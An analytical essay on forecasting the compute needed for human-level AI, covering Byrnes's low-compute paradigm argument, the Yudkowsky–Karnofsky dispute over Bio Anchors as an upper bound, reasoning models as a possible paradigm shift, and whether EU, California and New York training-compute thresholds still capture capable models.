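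Some AI systems get more from limited experience by learning to predict their surroundings and then practising on those predictions. EfficientZero V2 (2024) beat the human average across a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It did badly on some games with rare rewards, and it used extra computation at each step to reduce the experience it needed. According to the essay, more general systems will probably involve the same trade-off, and the compute needed to train human-level AI is estimated to be at least 1,000 times what the best consumer card can provide.

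There are exceptions. In one experiment the essay cites, researchers trained language models on about 160 million tokens of artificial grid patterns before ordinary text. The models then learned the text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, so the method saved both data and compute. The gain is real but tiny compared with the gap between models and people.

Byrnes answers in the comments that his estimate rests mainly on the brain's computation, not on how little data people need. He also argues that prior experience alone doesn't explain why people need so little, because no existing program can spend the equivalent of 18 years on books, videos and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

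### Small networks that solve puzzles

In 2025, two very small networks did surprisingly well on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Each network runs repeatedly on its own answer to improve it.

Sapient Intelligence's Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters. Its developers reported a score of 40% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC-AGI test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 32% on puzzles it keeps private and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation also found that an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points when it refined its answers in the same loop, so repeated refinement explained more of the result than the new architecture did.

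Samsung's Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters. Samsung reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, while the ARC Prize Foundation measured 40% and about 6%. Training took around three days on four H100s. At full speed, the GPUs would have performed about 10²¹ FLOP in that time, roughly half the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

These networks show that a narrow reasoning task can take far less compute than a general language model needs for it. They don't show the same for general ability. Their developers trained them on ARC-style puzzles, including the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, and the networks can't hold a conversation or write a program. Stockfish, which is similarly narrow, plays superb chess on an old computer. To support Byrnes, a small network would have to learn many unrelated tasks without its designers adapting it to each one.

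### Would a weaker version appear first?

Byrnes's critics expect a new paradigm to work poorly at first and improve gradually. Once it began to do something useful, companies would put money and researchers into it. Developers would then probably reach human level by running an inefficient version on a lot of hardware, and reduce the compute later.

Go and image recognition support the second part of this. KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the compute of an earlier replication of AlphaGo Zero, and the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years. If the first human-level system needed 50 times Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP, the total would be 10²⁴ FLOP. That is far too much for one gaming card but only a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute.

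Byrnes replies that the early versions may not look useful. Language models became impressive quickly because they imitate human writing. A method that learns everything for itself would first have to master language and then do work that language models can't, and he thinks most of the difficulty comes before it can do that work. He expects that getting from there to AI that far surpasses people would take at most 30 person-years of research and at most two years. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took little extra work to get from skilled human play to far beyond it.

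He adds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers generally get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they know what they are trying to build. He cites language models, where he credits better learning algorithms with a less than tenfold saving in compute since the transformer. He calls this weak evidence and says he hasn't checked image recognition, where a 44-fold fall in compute counts against his claim. KataGo's saving was just as large, but its paper has a single author, which suggests that later improvements don't require a large industry.

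Critics also ask why nobody has found such a valuable method already. Byrnes answers that some simple ideas come late, such as putting wheels on suitcases. Another explanation is that, until recently, few researchers had enough compute for even one experiment with as much computation as a human brain does in childhood, and the method may be hard to recognise in smaller experiments.

### How much compute does a discovery take?

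A method that needs little compute once it works can still take a lot to discover. Forethought gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a small experiment but improves it a thousandfold in a large one. In a small test, that method might look like dozens of others.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic objected that the three largest advances in the team's list all began in tiny experiments. Both sides have a point about the transformer, since a small training run in 2017 was enough to show that it beat Google's LSTM system, but not how much its advantage might grow.

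*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 improvements in language-model pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. It estimates the total FLOP used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. Half would have been possible with no more total compute than GPT-2's training run, or with hardware no faster than eight H100s. Both limits are small, and eight H100s at full speed could repeat the GPT-2 run in under three days.

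However, half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. If the most valuable ones also took the most compute to develop, a compute limit would have slowed progress more than the count suggests. The list also consists of improvements to an established kind of model, and it leaves out failed experiments on ideas that never reached Llama 3 or V3. It shows that small groups can make useful discoveries within a paradigm, but it is weak evidence about how much compute it takes to find a new one.

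### What the installed hardware could do

If the requirement is as low as Byrnes thinks, developers could start scaling the method as soon as they had it working, without waiting for better chips or larger data centres. The table shows how long different amounts of training would take at full speed. The last column is for 500,000 H100s, about as many GPUs as OpenAI had in early 2025.

| Training compute | One RTX 4090 | Eight H100s | 500,000 H100s |
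|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP (20 years at 10¹² per second) | 3 months | 22 hours | about 1 second |
| 2 × 10²² FLOP (a thousandth of GPT-4) | 7.6 years | 29 days | 40 seconds |
| 6.3 × 10²² FLOP (20 years at 10¹⁴ per second) | 24 years | 3 months | 2 minutes |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 7,600 years | 79 years | 11 hours |

Nobody could finish a run in seconds, because some steps have to follow others and data has to travel between chips, but the times show how much spare capacity there would be. A company could repeat the experiment thousands of times, train a much larger version, or run many copies. If each copy needed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 500,000 H100s could run 5 million of them at human speed, unless memory limited the number first.

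People call this stock of hardware, which a new method could use, a compute overhang. Some argue that inventing human-level AI sooner would be safer because the overhang grows every year. Byrnes thinks that argument no longer holds because enough chips already exist for a sudden change.

Small groups might find the method first, but they wouldn't necessarily keep their lead. A large data centre takes a year or two to build, so companies that already own one could copy a published idea well before a newcomer could build its own. Those companies would have less of an advantage if the inventors kept the method secret and needed only a few chips.

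The thousandfold errors considered earlier moved the forecast date by a few years. This kind of error has a different effect, because once developers can already buy enough compute, the arrival date depends on when someone finds the method. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years from 2025 and stresses that nobody knows.

### Which observations would favour each side?

The best evidence for Byrnes's view would be a program that starts from random settings and learns several unrelated skills on a few chips, from about as much experience as a person gets. It would not have to reach human level. A system that learned a language from 200 million tokens and then learned to control an unfamiliar robot within hours would already do more than present methods can. Independent researchers would need to repeat the result and count all the compute, including what was used by any larger model that produced the training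 data.

Byrnes would lose his main reason for expecting a new paradigm if language models began to found and run large companies without help. Evidence that each signal in the brain takes about 100 FLOP to reproduce, with no shortcut, would undermine his compute estimate even if he were right about the paradigm.

Self-driving cars offer a more specific test. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with around two years of varied driving experience, could drive as well as a person. The system would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer. Success would show that known methods can learn from a human amount of experience given enough compute. If a much smaller system drove as well using a new algorithm, that would support Byrnes's view.

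## Does a requirement estimated in one paradigm bound the next?

A compute estimate based on today's methods could still serve as an upper limit after a paradigm shift. If the old method can reach an ability with a certain amount of compute, nobody needs more than that, whatever researchers invent later. Karnofsky defends Bio Anchors on these grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that such estimates provide almost no information about when advanced AI will arrive.

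### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wrote his essay as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. He argues that the arrival date depends on how much compute developers can get, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much compute AI takes at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AI arrives in the first year t when

A(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters can plot available compute, A(t), but they have no way to measure the state of knowledge, K(t), and know almost nothing about R, the function that converts K(t) into a compute requirement. Knowledge accumulates, so the requirement falls over time and should eventually meet available compute, but Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone can work out when.

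Bio Anchors estimates R for the knowledge of 2020 and assumes that it then halves every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky objects because he expects developers to find a new route that uses compute differently, rather than simply follow the same route more efficiently. He thinks Cotra's parameter counts might not apply to the resulting design.

He compares compute with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison looks absurd because we know brains and chips use energy very differently. He thinks brains and future AI systems will use computation just as differently, and that we find the compute comparison more convincing only because we know less about it.

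Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied in December 2021 that he would take an energy forecast seriously if AI performance rose steadily with power use, if AI systems were just approaching the brain's power use, and if there were no better measure. Compute meets those conditions much better, since scaling laws relate it directly to a model's error. But a scaling law describes one method, so this answer is weaker if the method changes.

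### Moravec's missing training run

Yudkowsky's main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a mind. In 1988, programmers typically wrote a chess program and ran it, with at most some tuning beforehand, so Moravec had little reason to add a huge training run to his estimate. Deep learning later made training a major part of the compute requirement. An estimate made under one paradigm can therefore be too low for the next because it leaves out a stage that didn't exist yet.

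Some readers of the essay thought it treated Moravec unfairly. One pointed out that Moravec expected human-level computing power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, but in a $1,000 personal computer only by 2030. This reader took him to be predicting major effects from AI between those dates. If that reading is right, his forecast hasn't clearly failed.

Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050, and Yudkowsky suspects that its adjustable inputs let Cotra arrive at a number that felt reasonable. Karnofsky answered that his own median was 40 years away, and that "a few decades" had been a fairly good forecast for the past few decades. The report's match with Platt's law is a reason to check its inputs, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

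### Testing a steady rate of progress

Yudkowsky tested Cotra's assumption of steady algorithmic progress against two past cases. If compute requirements halve every two to three years, methods from 2017 should have been enough to match GPT-2, from 2019, with about twice its compute. Likewise, methods from 2006 should have been enough to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

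The evidence on language supports him. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the transformer's gain, about sevenfold, is one of the lowest but still well above twofold. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a gain of roughly 700-fold at GPT-2's training compute, though this relies on a long extrapolation.

In Go, the playout program Crazy Stone might have reached professional strength with about 14 times AlphaGo's operations per move, if each doubling of compute had continued to add 100 rating points. That multiple is within Yudkowsky's range, but Crazy Stone already had nine years of improvements over the programs of 2006. If each doubling had instead added 10% fewer points than the one before, it would have needed more than a billion times AlphaGo's operations. A steady halving probably underestimates the effect of this shift too.

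Cotra replied in the comments that her compute requirement for a given year allows for methods developed after that year. She imagines giving a good research team, about the size of AlphaGo's, practically unlimited money and two to five years to solve the task. The requirement is the compute the team would buy under its best plan. She thinks such a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more.

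By this definition, Yudkowsky's tests are too strict, because the team could have invented some of the later methods itself. But the definition makes Cotra's estimate harder to check, since the estimate depends on a guess about what the team would have discovered.

### The upper-bound defence

Karnofsky says that Bio Anchors estimates when one route to transformative AI will become affordable, without assuming that developers will build it with the methods of 2020. By the time that route is affordable, somebody will probably have taken it or a cheaper one. He calls the result a soft upper bound, meaning that the true requirement probably isn't higher but could be much lower.

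Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence in his essay, objecting that it assumes the old route works at all. If a method levels off below the target, more compute won't get it there, and the forecaster has no upper bound. He thought the GPT design would probably level off in this way. But Karnofsky thought something fairly close to GPT would probably succeed, given enough compute and decades of work on improvements and training environments.

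In the essay, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy accuses Yudkowsky of inconsistency. The spokesman argues that if paradigm shifts will predictably make the true requirement lower than the estimate, then the estimate is an upper bound. But if the old route might fail, the requirement could be higher than the estimate, so the estimate isn't predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He then separates his claim that the biological estimate tells us very little from his expectation, based on his own view of AI progress, that AI will come sooner than the Bio Anchors forecast.

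The two men's positions are closer than they first appear. Let T_old be the date when the old route succeeds and T_new the date when a new one does. AI arrives at the earlier of the two:

T = min(T_old, T_new)

As Karnofsky argues, the minimum can't be later than T_old. Yudkowsky accepts the formula but thinks T_old may be infinite, in which case T_old places no limit on T.

### When the bound holds

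The upper bound depends on three conditions:

- The old method can reach the ability with some finite amount of compute.
- The forecaster has extrapolated the old method's curve correctly.
- Developers abandon the old method only for a cheaper one.

The first two conditions are enough to bound the least compute that would work. The third matters when forecasting a date, because developers might reasonably abandon a workable method for one that takes more compute. Yudkowsky notes that deep learning used more compute than earlier methods but saved programmers' labour and, more importantly, reduced how much they needed to know. Such a switch would delay an ability only if the new method became affordable later than the old one.

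The table applies the old method's estimate to four abilities that a new method later reached.

| Ability | Estimate from the old method | Later method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-champion chess | 36 billion positions per move (Deep Blue) | 83,000 positions (Stockfish 8) | Valid, over 400,000 times too high |
| Professional Go | About 10²⁴⁰ positions per move (plain search) | 3 × 10¹³ operations per move, after 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training (AlphaGo) | Valid in theory, useless in practice |
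| AlexNet's accuracy | 5 × 10¹⁷ to about 10²⁸ operations (Fisher vectors) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (AlexNet) | Uncertain |
| Loss of an early-style transformer at 2023 scale | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP (LSTM) | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Probably valid, about 1,300 times too high |

Deep Blue played chess at world-champion level, so the compute it used is a secure upper bound on what that level requires. How far such a bound exceeds the true requirement depends on which old program sets it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the desktop program that won the 1995 computer championship, and found that modern algorithms could have won with about a fiftieth of the compute. The commenter also said that old algorithms basically can't reach the level of 2015 programs by using more compute. An old method can therefore give a usable bound for one level of play but not for a higher one.

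Plain search in Go meets the first condition only in theory. Without a fast way to judge positions, a search would have had to continue almost to the end of the game. With 250 legal moves per turn and 200 turns, even the most efficient alpha-beta search would examine about 250¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁴⁰, positions. This number is finite, but a forecaster could have concluded from it only that plain search was hopeless.

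The second condition is the problem for image recognition, because a forecaster in 2011 couldn't have known which end of the table's range was right, or whether Fisher vectors would reach the target at all.

The LSTM bound depends on the same long extrapolation as before. If LSTM performance had levelled off within the extrapolated range, LSTMs could not have matched the transformer and there would be no bound.

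AlphaZero is the clearest case of developers choosing a method that took more compute. Their choice couldn't have delayed the arrival of world-champion-level computer chess, because Deep Blue had reached that level twenty years earlier.

### Can a trend across methods provide the bound?

Mark Xu, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, suggests that more compute helps each algorithm only within a limited range, and that newer algorithms mainly extend this range. Performance can therefore keep rising smoothly with compute even though each older method levels off. If he is right, a forecaster could extrapolate the trend across successive methods without assuming that the current one will reach the target.

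Vanessa Kosoy replied that it's unclear why very different algorithms would follow one smooth trend. She also pointed out that Cotra gives most of the weight to anchors based on training a brain-sized network with modern algorithms (the three horizon anchors, which together get 65%). Xu's argument doesn't support these anchors, because modern algorithms might level off before networks reach that size, and their replacements might need a completely different amount of compute.

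The evolution anchor is less vulnerable to this objection because evolution did produce human intelligence. Its bound would hold if researchers could reproduce or improve on evolution's search with the same compute. But at 10⁴¹ FLOP, it is by far the loosest of Cotra's estimates.

### No lower bound and no median

Even a reliable upper bound on the compute AI needs does not establish a lower bound. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a 1995 home computer. Measurements of current methods cannot rule out this possibility or the similar one that Byrnes defends.

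The brain doesn't provide a lower bound either, because a computer might reach the same intelligence with less computation. Yudkowsky argues that neurons can perform only about 100 steps in sequence each second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can perform parallel steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't always perform sequential steps at the same time. Some tasks that take the brain a lot of computation may therefore need much less on a chip.

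His other argument is that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. One commenter disputed this, and another replied that the brain's energy efficiency is largely irrelevant to how much computation it needs. The second objection, which resembles Yudkowsky's own point about the 20 watts, doesn't apply to the argument from sequential steps.

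An upper bound also doesn't determine a median. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will take at most 10³⁵ FLOP. One thinks every order of magnitude from 10²⁵ to 10³⁵ is equally likely, which gives a median of 10³⁰. The other considers only the range from 10³³ to 10³⁵ and gets a median of 10³⁴. Their median dates differ by 3.9 years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and by ten years if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

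Cotra nevertheless treated her result as a rough central estimate. She thought undiscovered routes that need less compute made it too late, but shortages of data, testing and other inputs made it too early, especially in the near term. How far these errors cancel out is a matter of judgement. Karnofsky's median of about 2060 was later than the model's 2052, because he thinks claims that AI will arrive soon need strong evidence.

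### Did GPT models level off?

In 2021, Yudkowsky made a guess that we can now partly check. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's estimate of human size and trained with the techniques of the time, would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". He guessed that it would perform like GPT-4, which didn't exist yet, but not much better.

The evidence so far suggests that pretraining had not levelled off at GPT-4's performance. GPT-4.5 used more pretraining compute than GPT-4 and scored at least as well as the earlier trend predicted. But OpenAI's next advances came mainly from reinforcement learning, so the success of later systems doesn't show how far pretraining alone would have gone.

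Nobody has run the experiment he described. He says Cotra's hypothetical model has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and receives 10¹³ training updates. If each update used one token, training would take about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly 900 times as much as GPT-4. His guess about GPT-4's level looks wrong, but pretraining could still plateau before that scale.

### Has the predicted shift happened?

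In 2026 Scott Alexander concluded on Astral Codex Ten that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had occurred. He took Yudkowsky to mean a change too large to count as ordinary algorithmic progress, like the one that made aeroplanes possible between 1900 and 1920. Alexander sees only two changes in the trends. Training compute began growing faster in about 2010, which Cotra already knew, and METR's task lengths began growing faster in about 2024. He considers the second change interesting but too small to be the shift Yudkowsky predicted.

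Alexander still credits Yudkowsky with a good argument for expecting AI before 2050. Either deep learning would succeed early, or researchers would have decades to find something better. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding early. Like Karnofsky's upper bound, this argument assumes that AI will come from whichever route gets there first, but it adds that a new route might well arrive before deep learning does.

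Alexander's verdict has two weaknesses. He relies partly on the smooth growth of capability measures, but effective compute can grow smoothly even through a paradigm shift. Five years is also a short test. Yudkowsky expected big shifts over three decades, allowed that AI arriving by 2025 might use methods much like those of 2021, and said he was much more confident that a shift would come than about when.

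He also set a lower threshold than Alexander's aeroplane comparison suggests, writing that even a fairly small shift within deep learning would invalidate Cotra's calculations if it cut compute by more than half in two years. His example was mixture of experts, which he doubted would succeed. Developers now use it widely, but its estimated gain of about twofold doesn't clearly meet his threshold.

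Reasoning models have a better claim to being a paradigm shift. They need roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute for the same results on mathematics and science tests, which is well beyond a halving, and some of the compute moved to reinforcement learning and longer answers. By the standard in Yudkowsky's essay, that is enough, at least for abilities that a program can check.

The case against calling reasoning models a new paradigm is that they still use transformers, still start from a pretrained base model, and improved much less at tasks such as creative writing. A tenfold change is also small compared with the 13 orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. It makes sense to call reasoning models a new paradigm in how developers use compute, but they are a much smaller change than the move from hand-designed features to deep networks.

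For these models, an estimate based on pretraining alone would have been a valid upper bound on training compute if an ordinary model could have reached the same score and developers had enough text to train it. The estimate would not have bounded total compute, because generating many long answers can use as much compute as was saved in training.

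## Do legal compute thresholds survive the shift to reasoning models?

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. Their thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, date from 2023, when pretraining took nearly all of a model's training compute and a larger run usually meant a more capable model. Reasoning models weaken the link between training compute and capability, because a short stage of reinforcement learning and longer answers can improve a model as much as a much larger pretraining run would.

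### The thresholds

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text.

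The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That threshold is about half of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can contest the presumption, for example with benchmark results, but can't argue that its safety measures make the model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

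California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning or modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its requirements apply mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which the law treats as a separate class.

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute. It also covered some models distilled from them, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act follows California's definition of a frontier model and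 also applies its $500 million revenue test.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had earlier used the same threshold, requiring developers to report models to the federal government if their training used more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What counts towards the EU threshold

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and the Commission interprets this broadly to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. It treats the large pretraining run as the start of a model's development, and anything the same provider does to the model afterwards as further development of the same model. A company therefore can't restart the count by renaming the model after fine-tuning.

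| Use of compute | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded examples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the new model reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

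If a provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

The guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning by name, but their general rule almost certainly covers it. Providers should count any compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, as reinforcement learning does. The practice answers a model writes during this stage also resemble private synthetic data. Writing them takes only about a quarter of the compute, so even if a court excluded that part, the rest would still count.

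A provider must estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as it develops the model.

A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

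### A base model just below the threshold

Suppose a developer uses 90% of a law's compute threshold to pretrain a model, then another 18% of the threshold for reinforcement learning.

| Law | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| California, SB 53 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
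| New York, RAISE Act | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes, from January 2027 |

California's law counts compute used for later modifications to a model, including reinforcement learning, toward its threshold. New York's law borrows the definition and would count the same compute if its regulators read it the same way. In both states, the developer's revenue also affects which duties apply.

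If only three-quarters of the reinforcement learning compute counted, the model's total would be 1.035 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still over the EU threshold. But the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a reported total of 1.08 × 10²⁵ could correspond to an actual total of anywhere from about 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵. The permitted error is larger than the whole reinforcement learning stage, so two honest developers with identical models could report totals on opposite sides of the threshold.

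The EU result probably changes if a second company does the reinforcement learning. That company adds only a fifth of the original training compute, and it normally becomes a provider only if it adds more than a third. The original provider's total stays at 9 × 10²⁴, so neither company has the extra duties, even though the finished model is the same. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third rule is only an indicator of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The outcome is less clear in California, where the law applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model.

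### Capable models below the threshold

Counting reinforcement learning compute matters only for models already close to the threshold. Training DeepSeek's R1-Zero, including the pretraining of its V3 base model, took about a third of the compute needed to reach the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's mathematics but accounted for at most about 2% of the total training compute.

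If reasoning training is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, a reasoning model trained with little more than 10²⁴ FLOP can match the mathematics and science performance of an ordinary model trained at the EU threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model that answers directly needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training to gain an ability, but one that reasons at length or makes many attempts needs only 10²⁴. That hundredfold reduction is at the top of the range Epoch AI found for reasoning models, and it wouldn't apply to every task.

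Distillation can make even smaller models capable without bringing them under regulation. Generating DeepSeek's example answers and training a 7-billion-parameter model on them took less than a ten-thousandth of the compute set by the EU threshold. The small model's own pretraining would also count toward the threshold, but the large model's training would not. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models only if their compute cost more than $5 million, far more than this distillation would cost. The California definition that replaced it appears to exempt distilled models above that cost too, unless their own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

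*Beyond Training* cites four ways, listed by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use unusually large amounts of inference compute. The Commission's counting rules should cover the first three when one company does all the work, because they count both fine-tuning compute and the compute used to produce any reused weights. The rules have no effect on the fourth, and *Beyond Training* found no threshold law that imposes any duty based on inference compute.

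### Could a law count inference compute?

The simplest approach would be to add up all the compute a model uses after release, but this would measure its popularity. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters uses about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write an answer of 32,768 tokens. Four billion such answers would use about 10²⁵ FLOP without making the model any more capable. Popularity may still matter, because some harms, such as those from biased answers, grow with use. For this reason, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model.

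A limit on compute per answer would be closer to a measure of ability, but users could avoid it by splitting a task into several requests. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) identifies further difficulties. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship depends on the task and the model. Several organisations can run the same system in parallel without knowing about each other. A system can also look up information that someone else used a lot of compute to produce. If a system keeps learning while people use it, training and inference are no longer clearly separate.

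In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord suggests keeping the training threshold but adding a lower one for reasoning models. A law could cover every model pretrained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, plus models above perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP whose later training lets them make good use of long answers. The second rule would cover R1-Zero but not the V3 base model, which used almost the same training compute. Regulators would need a test for whether a model benefits enough from longer answers. Leading developers now routinely train their models to reason, so the lower threshold would probably determine which of their models the law covers.

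Ord also explains why inference hasn't made training thresholds useless. Many ways of using more inference compute stop helping after a point, and getting further takes researchers a lot of work. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much inference compute might get little benefit from most of it.

### A poor measure or a useful first filter?

The main arguments for and against these thresholds appeared shortly before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. That July, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so the thresholds then in use would probably fail to reduce risk. Small models were already outperforming older, larger ones, and developers could improve a model with little or no additional training compute.

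Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended thresholds a few months earlier in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accepted that training compute is an imperfect sign of risk, but thought it was the best available way to choose which models regulators should examine more closely. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. Regulators would then use evaluations, not compute, to decide which safety measures a model needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also describes thresholds as a way to select potentially dangerous models for further attention.

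Reasoning models have strengthened Hooker's case more than Heim and Koessler's. When a compute threshold is used as a first filter, evaluation will clear the harmless models it flags. But nobody has to evaluate the dangerous models it misses, and low-compute reinforcement learning and distillation mainly increase the number of those. The EU can respond by designating individual models, but Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission has given lower priority to new rules on the criteria for doing so.

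Compute thresholds still cover the models most likely to show a new ability first. These usually come from the largest developers, whose pretraining runs can exceed 10²⁵ FLOP before any reinforcement learning. Smaller models tend to acquire the same ability later, through distillation or more efficient training. A threshold can therefore warn regulators early that an ability exists, but it won't identify everyone who later has it.

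*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, raises a more general objection. The AI Act originally defined AI systems without reference to any particular technology. Lawmakers added the compute thresholds when large models such as those behind ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and CERRE considers this a significant departure from the neutral approach. A threshold based on training compute stays useful only while developers use methods that make training compute informative.

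### Should the number rise or fall?

The EU threshold has mostly drawn criticism for being too low. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. That November, the technology industry group CCIA complained that the Commission's proposed amendments to the Act kept an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025).

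The amendments took effect in July 2026, and Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* says the rules for general-purpose models continue as planned. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but by April the Commission hadn't committed to an update. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

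Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what it is meant to identify. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, it should rise as developers use more compute. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would rise to 4.7 × 10²⁶ in three years. If it is meant to identify every model with a certain dangerous ability, it should fall as methods improve. At the threefold annual gain in efficiency that Epoch AI measured, it would fall to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP over the same period. The two resulting thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,000, without accounting for reasoning training.

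*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, 2025) recommends regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Regular reviews would keep the threshold up to date, but a regulator that wants to track both the leading models and a fixed level of danger would need either a second threshold or a direct test of ability for models below the threshold for leading models.
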